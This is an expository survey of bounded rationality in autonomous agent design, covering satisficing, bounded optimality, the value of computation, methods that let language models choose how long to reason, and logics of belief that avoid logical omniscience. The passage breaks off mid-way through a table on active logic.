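# Modelling bounded and irrational behaviour in autonomous agent design

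## Rational standards, limits and mistakes

An autonomous agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions without a person directing each step. Examples include delivery robots, chess programs and software assistants that book flights. Such agents run out of time and memory and hold false beliefs, and they work among people who forget things and misjudge odds. Many are nevertheless designed as if they, and the people and machines around them, reasoned without error. Researchers who study bounded and irrational behaviour ask which failings a designer should include in the agent's model of itself, which in its model of others, and which to leave out. They draw on economics, psychology and philosophy as well as computer science. These fields use the word "rational" differently, so it needs careful definition.

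### The parts of an agent

An agent's *control architecture* is the arrangement of components that turns its observations into beliefs, plans and actions. The architecture implements a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Two agents with different architectures can follow the same policy. For example, one may plan each move afresh while the other looks its moves up in a table. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) distinguish architecture from policy and consider what an agent does before they consider whether it thinks at all.

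One well-known architecture is the *BDI agent*, which stores explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A BDI delivery robot might store "the lift works" as a belief, and "parcel delivered" and "battery charged" as desires. Its intentions are the desires it has committed to for now, together with plans for achieving them.

Beliefs in such a program are often all-or-nothing. Other designs use a *belief state*, the probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states of the world. The forum post *Goal-directedness* shows why an agent needs one, using liar's dice, a game in which players roll their own dice, hide them, and take turns making claims about the whole collection. A player knows which combinations are possible but not which one is on the table, so the best starting point is to assign each combination a probability and adjust it as players make claims. The standard mathematical model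 of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or *POMDP*. At each step the agent acts, the hidden state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives a reward and an observation that gives partial evidence about the new state. Solving a POMDP means finding the policy, a mapping from belief states to actions, that yields the most reward on average.

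### Rational belief and rational choice

Everyday talk runs two ideas together, as Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, points out. People apply a logical idea of rationality to thoughts: someone who asserts p, and asserts that p implies q, but refuses to accept q, falls foul of it. They apply an economic idea to choices, as when they criticise a person who keeps buying lottery tickets purely to make money. In the terms used here, a belief is rational when it is consistent with the agent's other beliefs and responds to evidence. A choice is rational when it maximises *expected utility*. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to the agent, and the expected utility of an action A weights each possible outcome S by its probability:

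EU(A) = Σ p(S | A) × U(S)

In Doyle's example, an action leads to an outcome worth 5 with probability 0.1 and to one worth 7 with probability 0.9. Its expected utility is 0.5 + 6.3 = 6.8, and a rational agent takes it unless some alternative has a higher expected utility.

The probabilities in that sum are the agent's own, so even perfect rationality does not require omniscience, as Russell and Subramanian note. A false belief can be entirely rational. A traveller reads the timetable at a bus stop, believes that the bus leaves at nine and arrives in good time, but the company has changed the schedule overnight. The traveller reasoned correctly. A second traveller stays at home because he dreamt that the bus would not come. His belief is true but irrational, since the dream gave him no evidence for it. Doyle remarks that many people would rather admit to being misinformed than to being irrational,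 which they take to mean stupid.

Some philosophers would examine the timetable case further before settling it. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) report a split between internalists, who hold that a belief's justification lies in the person's own reasons, and externalists, who hold that factors outside the person also count. An externalist might first ask whether that company's timetables are usually reliable.

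An agent can also make the right choice by luck or habit. Doyle calls a choice implicitly rational if it is the best one by the agent's preferences, even though the agent never compared the alternatives. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion may choose this way. Designers have reason to favour implicit rationality because it usually takes less computation than working out the best choice.

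### Why real agents fall short

Even consistency is out of reach for an agent with a modest stock of beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak for 140 logically independent beliefs. A full check would run to about 1.4 × 10^42 cases and occupy a very fast supercomputer for 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2^140, the number of ways to mark 140 statements true or false.)

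Rational choice can also require more computation than a decision is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory of rational choice, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon describes the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his surroundings, has stable preferences and can calculate which available action ranks highest on them. Simon wanted to replace him with someone who has *bounded rationality* and decides well enough under limits of time, memory, computation or information. He proposed that such a person makes decisions by *satisficing*, which means setting an *aspiration level*, looking at options one after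 another, and taking the first that reaches it. An optimiser looking for a flat would score every flat on the market for cost, size and distance from work, weigh each score by the chance of getting the flat, and compare the totals. A satisficer would decide what is good enough and take the first flat that meets that standard.

Setting the level at which a satisficer accepts an option is hard. If it is too low, the satisficer buys the first car on the lot, and working out a sensible level may take as much effort as optimising would have. There is also some doubt about whether satisficing is fully rational. In an early remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Simon says people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize", which makes it a second best. On a common interpretation that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, satisficing is itself the standard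 of rational action.

### Russell's four standards

Simon was mostly describing people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asked what a programmer should aim for, and distinguished four answers, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give in their textbook version:

- *Perfect rationality*: every action maximises expected utility, given the information so far. Thinking takes no time.
- *Calculative rationality*: the agent eventually returns the choice that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10^50 times too long.
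- *Bounded rationality*: Simon's notion, with satisficing as its method.
- *Bounded optimality*: the agent runs the program that achieves the highest expected utility possible on its actual hardware and in its environment.

The third entry in Russell and Subramanian's own list was instead metalevel rationality, which means finding the best combination of computation and action for each decision.

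Their example of a mail-sorting machine shows the differences. The machine scans an address and must send the letter to a bin before the next letter arrives, or it jams. Suppose the next letter always arrives after six seconds, and the machine has three recognition procedures, with figures taken from an illustration by Russell and Subramanian. The first takes two seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, the second takes five seconds for 0.5, and the third takes seven seconds for 0.7. A perfectly rational sorter would pick the best bin at once, which no real machine can do. A calculatively rational one runs the seven-second procedure and finishes one second too late. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.2 stops after two seconds. The bounded-optimal program runs only the five-second procedure, because running the two-second one first as a safeguard would delay the better answer until the seventh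 second. Russell and Subramanian prove more generally that, when the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

In symbols, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L(M)

Here M is the machine, which the two authors call the architecture (a narrower use of the word than in "control architecture"). L(M) is the set of programs that M can run, and V is the expected utility that program l earns on M across the set of environments **E**. Perfect rationality instead maximises over every conceivable policy, including those that no program on M could carry out in time. Restricting the search to L(M) guarantees that the standard has a solution. As Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence*, a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group, does better than all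 the rest.

The number of programs a machine can hold is finite but can be enormous. Eight megabytes of memory hold 2^26 bits and so allow 2^(2^26) different programs. Russell and Subramanian do not identify the best chess-playing program among them, though they do build provably bounded-optimal agents for a much simpler class of tasks. Bounded optimality therefore gives a designer a clear definition of success, but little help in achieving it outside such simple cases.

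### A standard or a description

All four of these design standards are defined without reference to how people think. In *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue that standards for machines must nevertheless take human thinking into account. People want machines they can understand and predict, partly because unpredictable machines frighten them and partly because cooperation depends on it. But decades of experiments have shown that people do not reason as logic and probability theory prescribe. A machine that did would reason unlike its users and strike them as eerie. Besold and Uckelman conclude that the norm for machine reasoning has to be how people do reason rather than how they ought to.

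The argument relies heavily on the step about eeriness, but they concede in a footnote that the evidence for the "uncanny valley", the revulsion people are said to feel at almost-human machines, is inconsistent. They also exclude pocket calculators and projects that aim at mathematically ideal agents. Nobody wants a mail sorter to misread addresses the way a tired clerk does. The argument is stronger for machines that work beside people, since a robot that cannot anticipate human reasoning will work poorly with them. But this is a reason to give the robot an accurate description of people, not to make it decide as they do.

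The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds prescriptive theories to the descriptive and normative kinds. A descriptive theory explains what people or machines do, a normative theory sets the standard for judging it, and a prescriptive theory recommends a procedure to a particular kind of agent. In the encyclopedia's example, Peano's axioms are the standard for arithmetic for both children and adults, but nobody teaches children from the axioms, and good lessons for the two groups differ. Bounded optimality seems to be prescriptive, since it keeps expected utility as the standard and recommends a program for a particular machine.

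Whether "irrational" is the right word for behaviour that suits an agent's limits is a separate quarrel. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi measure everything against perfect rationality, so that even Simon's bounded rationality counts as a type of irrationality, and then warn readers to treat the word with caution, because each of their types can be the best behaviour in the right setting:

| Type of "irrationality" | When it can be the best behaviour |
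|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | When resources are limited |
| Random behaviour | When an agent learns by trying things out, or plays a game in which the best strategy is a random mix |
| Profit non-maximising (passing up the option with the highest known payoff) | When opponents are irrational or hostile |
| Human irrationality in artificial agents | When agents interact with people |

They distinguish *perceived irrationality* from all of these. It arises when the observer does not know the agent's goals or understands the situation differently from the agent.

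Psychologists disagree about what counts as rational. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described Linda, a former philosophy student active in social causes, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky took probability theory as the norm and counted the answer as an error. Gerd Gigerenzer objects to norms that presuppose unlimited computing power, and calls a rule of thumb rational if it works in its environment. One of his rules, betting on the tennis player whose name you recognise, picked the winner in roughly 70% of Wimbledon matches.

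The view that rational standards should fit an agent's limits rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can". A bystander who cannot lift a ten-ton truck has no duty to lift it, and likewise nobody has a duty to check 10^42 cases. The philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee reply that evidence can support a belief that a person is unable to form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who cannot bring herself to assess the evidence of her son's guilt, even though it still points to his guilt.

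How far a limit excuses an error surely depends on the case. A limit completely excuses inconsistency among 140 beliefs, but it excuses the Linda answer much less, because applying the correct rule takes a single comparison. Since "irrational" covers both cases, naming the limit or the mistake is usually more informative.

### Having a limit, representing it, imitating it

Discussions of bounded agents often don't clearly distinguish between having a limit, representing it and imitating a failing. A chess program that plays against the clock *has* a limit whatever its programmer does, because its speed is finite. It *represents* that limit if it stores an estimate of how long a deeper search would take and uses that estimate to decide whether to continue. It *imitates* a failing if the programmer makes it blunder occasionally so that beginners can enjoy the game.

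Doyle argues for representing a reasoner's limits, because a reasoner that anticipates them can answer "I don't know" at once and spend the time saved on questions it can answer. One that keeps drawing conclusions until its deadline will succeed on some problems and unpredictably fail on others that look the same. But a limit can also shape a design without being represented in it. Doyle's soldier ducks at the whistle of a shell without estimating the danger, which is a good habit because estimating takes time. The bounded-optimal mail sorter also contains no record of its six-second deadline, because its designer accounted for the deadline beforehand.

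Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish agents whose designers deliberately gave them human biases from agents that acquired them unintentionally, usually from data. A language model that repeats a prejudice from its training text has a failing, but this doesn't show that the model represents that failing or that anyone wanted it there.

An agent's model of other agents is separate from its own reasoning, and a designer can get one right and the other wrong. A robot that calculates flawlessly still needs to allow for an owner who forgets things. A slow robot with crude reasoning may treat everyone it meets as a perfect optimiser, which can lead it to a poor choice however carefully it plans. Some theories link the two. In *level-k thinking*, from economics, a level-0 player follows a naive rule and ignores what others might do, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and a level-2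 player makes the best reply to level 1. Every player above level 0 therefore assumes that the others are slightly more limited than itself, but agent design doesn't require this assumption.

### Kinds of failing, and the far shop

The failings that an agent might have, or might attribute to someone else, fall roughly into five kinds.

- *Random error* is a slip: the agent meant to do one thing and did another. Slips have no preferred direction and tend to average out.
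- *Forgetting* is the loss of information the agent once had. It can follow a pattern. In an experiment by Macrae and MacLeod, people received twenty facts about a fictional island. Those who practised ten of them remembered the other ten worse than people who had practised none.
- *False belief* is a belief that does not match the world, whether or not it was reasonable to form it.
- *Defective inference* draws conclusions that the premises do not support, as in the Linda case, or misses conclusions that they do support.
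- *Biased choice* leans in one direction every time, so more observations do not wash it out. Loss aversion is the usual example. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and a 2024 meta-analysis put the average at 1.97.

It can be hard to tell a false belief from a preference, because both can explain the same choices. For example, people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, with the crossover at about one third. The traditional reading is that they misjudge the odds, which would make this a matter of false belief. On another reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, they know the odds but prefer to act as if the odds were different.

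An example shows why the sorting matters. Two shops sell the same bread, and a person walks to the farther one five days in a row. This may be a slip, though that becomes less plausible by about the third day. Perhaps the person believes that the near shop is shut. Each walk is then a rational choice based on a false belief, and the walks will continue until the belief changes. Or perhaps the person likes the far shop, for the walk or the company. In that case the person has made no mistake, and an observer who thinks otherwise has left something out of the person's utility. A household robot designed to help should mention that the near shop is open if the person falsely believes it is shut. If the person likes the far shop, the remark is useless and may be irritating.

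Choosing the goal that best fits an agent's behaviour can identify the wrong goal. *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "The wasp wants sugar" predicts its behaviour fairly well, but "the wasp wants to be in the trap" predicts it better, even though nobody believes the wasp wants that.

A definition by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, which Besold and Uckelman discuss, suggests a more direct test. Behaviour is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. If the walker switches to the near shop after being told that it is open, her long walks were a mistake by her own standards. If she keeps taking them, they probably were not. Many agents cannot use this test because they can only observe people, not talk to them.

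## How an agent can budget its own thinking

A chess program that works out whether a deeper search is worth the time is doing *metareasoning*, or reasoning about its own reasoning. Designers usually treat each further computation as an action worth taking only if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the time and computing power it uses. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein recommends metareasoning as more promising than bounded optimality, which he considers hard to achieve in practice.

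### The value of a computation

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two routes. Route A is worth 10. Route B is worth 15 with probability 0.25 and 7 with probability 0.75, which averages 9, so the robot prefers A. It could first run a check that reveals B's actual value. If B is worth 15, the robot switches to B. Otherwise it stays with A. Checking therefore raises the expected value of the trip from 10 to 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 10 = 11.25, so the check is worth running only if the resources it uses are worth less than 1.25.

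The general formula goes back to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the *value of computation* of a computation c essentially as follows:

VOC(c) = E[max EU(a | b′)] − max EU(a | b) − cost(c)

Here b is the agent's current belief state, b′ is its belief state after the computation, and each maximum is over the available actions a. The agent runs the computation with the highest value. If no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

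A computation has value only if it might change the choice. If B could never be worth more than 9.5, the check would be useless however unsure the robot was about B. An unreliable check is worth less. If it is right only 80% of the time, the robot should still follow it, but the expected gain before costs drops from 1.25 to 0.55.

The check might be a phone call or a calculation from a traffic map that the robot already stores. A perfect reasoner would not need the calculation, because it would already know everything that follows from the map. If the check is a calculation, the 0.25 measures the robot's uncertainty about the result of its own arithmetic, much as Savage's bettor is uncertain about a remote digit of π.

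### Looking one step ahead

The formula is harder to apply when one computation makes others possible. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that the value of a computation depends on these later computations as well as on its immediate effect. Calculating this value exactly would require considering every sequence of thoughts the agent might have.

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, avoided this by valuing each computation as if it were the last one before acting, which they called a *single-step assumption*. Their program for the board game Othello used this assumption to choose its search steps. It soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the result, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions, so the advantage came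 from choosing better which positions to examine.

Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption does not hold in general, as a change to the route example illustrates. Suppose B is worth 15 only if two bridges are both open, each with probability one half, and 7 otherwise. The chance of 15 is still 0.25. Each check subtracts 0.6 from the robot's total. One check alone raises the expected value of the chosen route by only 0.5, so a robot that looks one step ahead sets off on route A at once. The best plan is to check one bridge and, if it is open, check the other. This plan raises the expected value of the chosen route by 1.25, and its checks subtract an expected 0.9.

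One remedy is to treat thinking as a sequential decision problem. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes a *metalevel Markov decision process*, in which the states are the agent's belief states and the actions are computations, plus one action that means "stop and act". In the conference version of that paper, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) had a program learn a policy for such problems. The learned policy came close to optimal on three kinds of task: deciding when to stop, dividing computation between options, and planning.

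### Anytime algorithms

Stopping early is useful only if there is an answer to return. The mail sorter's seven-second procedure produces nothing until it finishes. An *anytime algorithm* has an answer ready whenever the agent interrupts it, and the answer tends to improve with time. The designer can measure beforehand how quality grows with running time and store the curve. Suppose a route planner has the curve below and each second of delay reduces the plan's value by 1.5.

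| Seconds of planning | Expected value of the route | Value minus cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 11 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 11 |

The planner should stop after three seconds, because the fourth second adds only 1. Looking one step ahead gives the right answer here because each second adds less than the one before. If the curve were flat for a while and then jumped, as it can when a search finds a shortcut, a planner using the same rule would stop too soon.

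### Does the budgeting need a budget?

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. If an agent must justify every computation by calculating its value, that calculation needs justifying too, and so on without end. Even the first such calculation can leave the agent worse off. Suppose a robot loses 0.3 working out whether to run a check, then loses another 1 running it. The check gains it only 1.25, so it would have done better to leave by route A immediately.

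An agent can stop the regress with a fixed rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle, 1988) describes "laws of thought" that determine what reasoning an agent does automatically. The agent may choose or revise these laws deliberately, but it takes no time or attention to decide whether to apply them. However, a fixed rule will sometimes be wrong for the case at hand.

Bounded optimality moves the work of choosing a good rule from the running agent to its designer. The designer compares whole programs, counting the time each one spends on metareasoning, and installs the best. The delivery robot then needs only the rule "check if the price is below 1.25", which takes one comparison. The designer's time is limited too, so in principle the same regress could arise during design, but the designer chooses the rule once and the robot may use it thousands of times. A weaker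 standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, makes the designer's search easier. It requires only that, on hard enough problems, the program match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

Whether the benefits of metareasoning outweigh its overhead has to be measured. Callaway and colleagues tested their learned policy on an emergency-management problem, in which the agent must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and the policy was still useful after they counted the overhead. The regress is therefore a good objection to requiring the best possible decision at every level, but a poor one to metareasoning itself, which only has to provide more benefit than its overhead takes away.

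### Attention and loss of control

The examples so far assume that the agent knows what it is thinking about. An agent with many goals also has to decide which of them deserve any thought at all, and new ones can arise while it is busy. The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleagues designed an architecture for this situation, H-CogAff, which Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, describe. It has three layers:

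- A *reactive* layer runs many fast processes in parallel. They sense the world, raise alarms and generate motives.
- A *management* layer deliberates and plans, but can handle only a few things at once.
- A *meta-management* layer monitors and controls the management layer. It can, for example, postpone thinking about a new goal.

Each new motive receives an *insistence* value, a quick estimate of its importance and urgency. A filter lets the motive interrupt deliberation only if its insistence exceeds a threshold, which varies with circumstances. A hungry agent that spots food will normally consider approaching it. If the agent is under attack, the threshold will be higher, and the agent may not notice the motive.

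The mechanism that assigns insistence cannot deliberate, because its purpose is to protect deliberation from interruption. It has to use rough rules of thumb, which will sometimes be wrong. This leads to what Beaudoin and colleagues call *perturbance*, a state in which motives tend to disrupt deliberation even if the agent's reflective processes try to prevent it. For example, a robot's faulty battery sensor might raise a very insistent alarm every second. Even if the meta-management layer has determined that the battery is fine, the alarm keeps passing the filter and the robot cannot finish a plan. Beaudoin and colleagues apply the idea to grief and early romantic love, in which people cannot stop thinking about someone.

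Nobody programs perturbance into such an agent. Sloman and Monica Croucher argued in 1981 that robots would have human-like emotional states as a by-product of mechanisms built for other purposes. In the terms of the previous section, the robot *has* this failing, rather than a designer's *imitation* of it.

The case for perturbance rests on reasoning about design rather than measurements on a working robot, and it depends on the reflective layer being unable to overrule the filter. A designer could allow this, but then an agent absorbed in a plan might suppress a real alarm. Perturbance seems to be a likely drawback of one sensible way to settle that trade-off, but it is less clear that every agent with limited attention must experience it.

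### Language models that choose how long to reason

Language models have made these questions practical. A *reasoning model* writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers, and each token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and costs money. The user often sets the budget. OpenAI's models, for example, accept an effort level from "none" to "max". *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting of another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from 25 to 100 lifted its average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. But a user who picks one setting for every question cannot know which ones need the extra tokens.

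De Sabbata and colleagues trained models to decide for themselves, using a reward modelled on the value of computation:

reward = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × length(z)

Here x is the question, y the correct answer, z the chain of reasoning, and π the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helped, and γ is the penalty per token. For each question the model wrote four chains. The researchers kept those with above-average reward, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. Calculating the reward requires the correct answer, which is available only in training. At run time the model relies on the habits it has learned, so this method also moves work from the running agent to its designer.

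*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a simpler choice between thinking at length and skipping thinking. Training adds a bonus δ to the score of any response that skips. Skipping scores higher when it lowers accuracy by less than δ, so δ acts as a penalty for thinking. A model that always thinks would never discover skipping, so half of the training responses are forced to skip.

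Another approach leaves the model unchanged and stops its reasoning from outside. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small classifier, or *probe*, to estimate from the model's internal activations the chance that each intermediate answer was right, and ended the reasoning once that estimate was high enough. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) tried a cruder rule on models that reason about images, stopping them once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps.

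| Method | Accuracy | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Value-of-computation reward, 3-billion-parameter model | 50.1%, against 47.4% for training on correct chains of any length | 23% fewer tokens |
| Same reward, 8-billion-parameter model | 63.5%, against 61.9% | 32% fewer tokens |
| AdaptThink, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 2.4 points higher on average over three mathematics tests | 53% shorter responses |
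| Probe | No loss | Up to 24% fewer tokens |
| Stop after two unchanged steps | 63.2%, against 66.5% | 70% fewer steps |

The evidence for savings is stronger than the evidence for gains in accuracy. In the value-of-computation experiment, the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, so it is safer to call accuracy "no worse" than "better". Choosing when to think makes a clear difference in AdaptThink, because the same 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 12.7 points when it skipped thinking on every question.

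### Predicting when more reasoning will help

These results show that a model can learn roughly which questions are easy, and that its activations contain information about whether it already has the right answer. A probe trained to detect this on one subject doesn't always work well on others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe trained on school arithmetic scored 0.82 on arithmetic and 0.56 on logic puzzles. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) proposes having the model itself judge whether its thoughts are enough to answer the question, but it cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, particularly about wrong answers, and become more so the longer they reason.

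To estimate the value of computation, an agent needs to know whether its answer is right and, if it is wrong, whether more thought would correct it. A model may have low confidence both on a problem it is about to solve and on one it will never solve, but only the first deserves more tokens.

More thinking can even make a model's answers worse. Caldarella and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at every step and forced it to answer, in effect treating it as an anytime algorithm. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model Qwen3 scored 37.0% with no reasoning and 55.8% with its full reasoning. It would have scored 77.9% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer.

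No real agent could follow that stopping rule, since it requires knowing the correct answer. The figure probably also includes some luck, because a model that switches among the four options of a GPQA question will often pass through the right one. Luck doesn't seem to explain all of it, though, because in the tests with images, models abandoned correct answers more often on open questions, where lucky hits are rarer, than on multiple-choice ones. The early-stopping rule in the last row of the table did not achieve this gain; it saved most of the steps but lost 3.3 points.

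Models do worse when several problems share one budget. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with a single token limit per exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and spent less on the later ones. In the 20-question exams, the number of tokens a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with the points it was worth. Splitting the tokens equally among the questions would have raised all seven models' scores on these exams, by 5 points on average. In one set of 10-question exams, 32% of the tokens were wasted on questions that the same model failed even when it had a large budget for each one alone. Telling the models to plan their budget spread the tokens more evenly but did not shift more of them to the more valuable questions.

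*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested how well models budget when they plan before they start. Twenty models, in 30 configurations, chose problems from a pool, put them in order and assigned tokens to each. Each model's budget was half the tokens it had earlier used on the whole pool. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the best possible plan, the average score was 0.10 when the token assignments were only advice and −0.60 when they were binding.

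The second figure is somewhat harsh on the models, because the random order used for comparison had no binding token allocations, and a problem scored nothing if its allocation was even one token less than it had taken earlier. The models' estimates were still poor. Keeping each model's choice and order of problems but dividing the tokens equally among those problems recovered 57% of the difference between the two scores.

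Greater general ability does not seem to make a model better at budgeting its thinking. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems to solve within one shared budget and compared each model with an ideal allocation, worked out in hindsight from that model's results on single problems. The ideal allocation did better in 71 of 72 comparisons. Some gap is unavoidable because no agent has hindsight, but the size of the gap was unrelated to the models' scores on a composite of more than fifty other benchmarks.

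Wang and colleagues then imposed a rule on three of the models, which were working with tools and a tight budget: try every problem once before taking a second step that counts against the budget on any of them. The rule helped all three models in programming, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from solving 2.60 of six problems to 4.10, against an ideal of 4.90. It hurt two of the three in abstract reasoning, where Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48. They attribute the difference to feedback. A failed test shows the model where more work will help, while a brief attempt at an abstract puzzle uses up budget and reveals little about whether a longer one would succeed.

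## Reasoning with missing inferences and contradictory beliefs

An agent that stops thinking early misses some conclusions, so an accurate description of its beliefs must allow for gaps. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, describes two imaginary chess programs that overlook these gaps. One asks whether the other knows the rules of chess, and it does. Chess is a finite game, so the rules settle whether White can force a win. Both programs conclude that anyone who knows the rules must also know the answer, so they agree there is no reason to play. But neither could ever search enough of the possible games to find out.

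### Logical omniscience

The programs assume *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Standard logics of belief make the same assumption. They describe an agent by the possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, that fit its beliefs. The agent believes a sentence if it is true in all of those worlds. If φ logically implies ψ, then ψ is true in every world where φ is true, so an agent that believes φ also believes ψ.

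1. If Bφ, then φ is true in every world that the agent considers possible.
2. Since φ implies ψ, ψ is true in all of those worlds too.
3. Therefore Bψ.

The agent also believes every logical truth, however complicated, because logical truths hold in all possible worlds. Contradictory beliefs are worse because they make the agent believe every sentence. No possible world makes both φ and ¬φ ("not φ") true, so if an agent believes both, no world is compatible with its beliefs. Every sentence is then trivially true in all compatible worlds, because there are none.

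Jaakko Hintikka, who founded this approach, recognised in 1962 that a person who knows p may fail to see that p entails q. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, he proposed calling q "defensible" given what the person knows. On that reading, the logic describes what is implicit in an agent's beliefs. This may help a designer who wants to know what a robot could work out in principle, but it is little help in predicting what the robot will do in the next ten seconds.

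Suppose a delivery robot has three beliefs: today is Tuesday (T), if it is Tuesday then the lift is shut (T → S), and if the lift is shut then parcels go up the ramp (S → R). In the standard logic, the robot also believes S and R. A real robot may have inferred S but not R. If its camera then shows the lift running, it may also come to believe ¬S. In the standard logic, it would then believe every statement, including those unrelated to the lift.

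### Four ways to weaken the logic

In the *deduction model*, which Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, proposed for robots, an agent has a starting list of sentences and a process that derives some of their consequences, though not necessarily all. It believes whatever it can derive:

beliefs(a) = all sentences derivable from base(a) by rules(a)

Suppose the robot's only rule is *modus ponens*, which leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. It derives S and R. It has no rule that leads from T → S and ¬S to ¬T, so it doesn't doubt that today is Tuesday when it sees the lift running. It now believes both S and ¬S, but it does not believe there is a fire, because its rule does not lead to that conclusion.

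Each agent has its own rules, so a robot can attribute weaker rules to a colleague than it uses itself. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) replaced the rules with any computational process that meets certain constraints. They showed that one agent can then reason soundly about another's beliefs by simulating the other's process, if it knows what that process is. Ordinary rules also take no account of time. A robot with modus ponens believes both S and R whether it has had an hour or a millisecond to think, unless the designer adds a rule that limits the number of steps.

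*Awareness logic* keeps the possible worlds but requires an agent to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it (Fagin and Halpern, 1985, *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*). In the usual formulation, an agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes it, in the earlier, omniscient sense, and is also aware of it. If the robot's awareness list includes S but not R, the robot explicitly believes that the lift is shut (S) but not that parcels go up the ramp (R). A robot can model a new colleague who has never heard of the ramp by leaving every sentence about the ramp off the colleague's list.

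The list can have any contents, which makes the logic flexible but not very informative. It may include "S and T" and omit "T and S". Fagin and Halpern accept this, because a program with limited time might establish one and not the other. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, objects that a designer who knows what belongs on the list could use that knowledge to define belief directly, without the rest of the logic. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, partly answer this objection with a logic that computes an agent's awareness from its stored beliefs.

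Analysing such agents can still take whoever does it a lot of computation, even if the agents themselves are simple. Lorini and Song show that checking whether a description in this logic could be true of any set of agents is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case.

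The filter does little to limit the effects of contradictions. Once the robot implicitly believes both S and ¬S, it implicitly believes everything, and so it explicitly believes every sentence on its list. Fagin and Halpern addressed this with a separate logic that treats an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. The robot's timetable cluster might contain S while its camera cluster contains ¬S, and neither affects the other. But the robot then misses sound conclusions whose premises lie in different clusters.

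*Active logic* represents the passage of time. It developed from Drapkin and Perlis's *Step-Logics*, which proposed studying the steps of an agent's reasoning at a given moment instead of all the conclusions it ever reaches. If the agent has φ and φ → ψ at one step, it has ψ at the next. The robot's reasoning might go as follows.

| Step | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot starts with T, T → S and S → R |
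| 1 | It infers S, while its camera adds ¬S |
| 2 | It infers R from S, and notices that S and ¬S clash |
| 3 | It suspends S and ¬S, and withdraws R because R depended on S |

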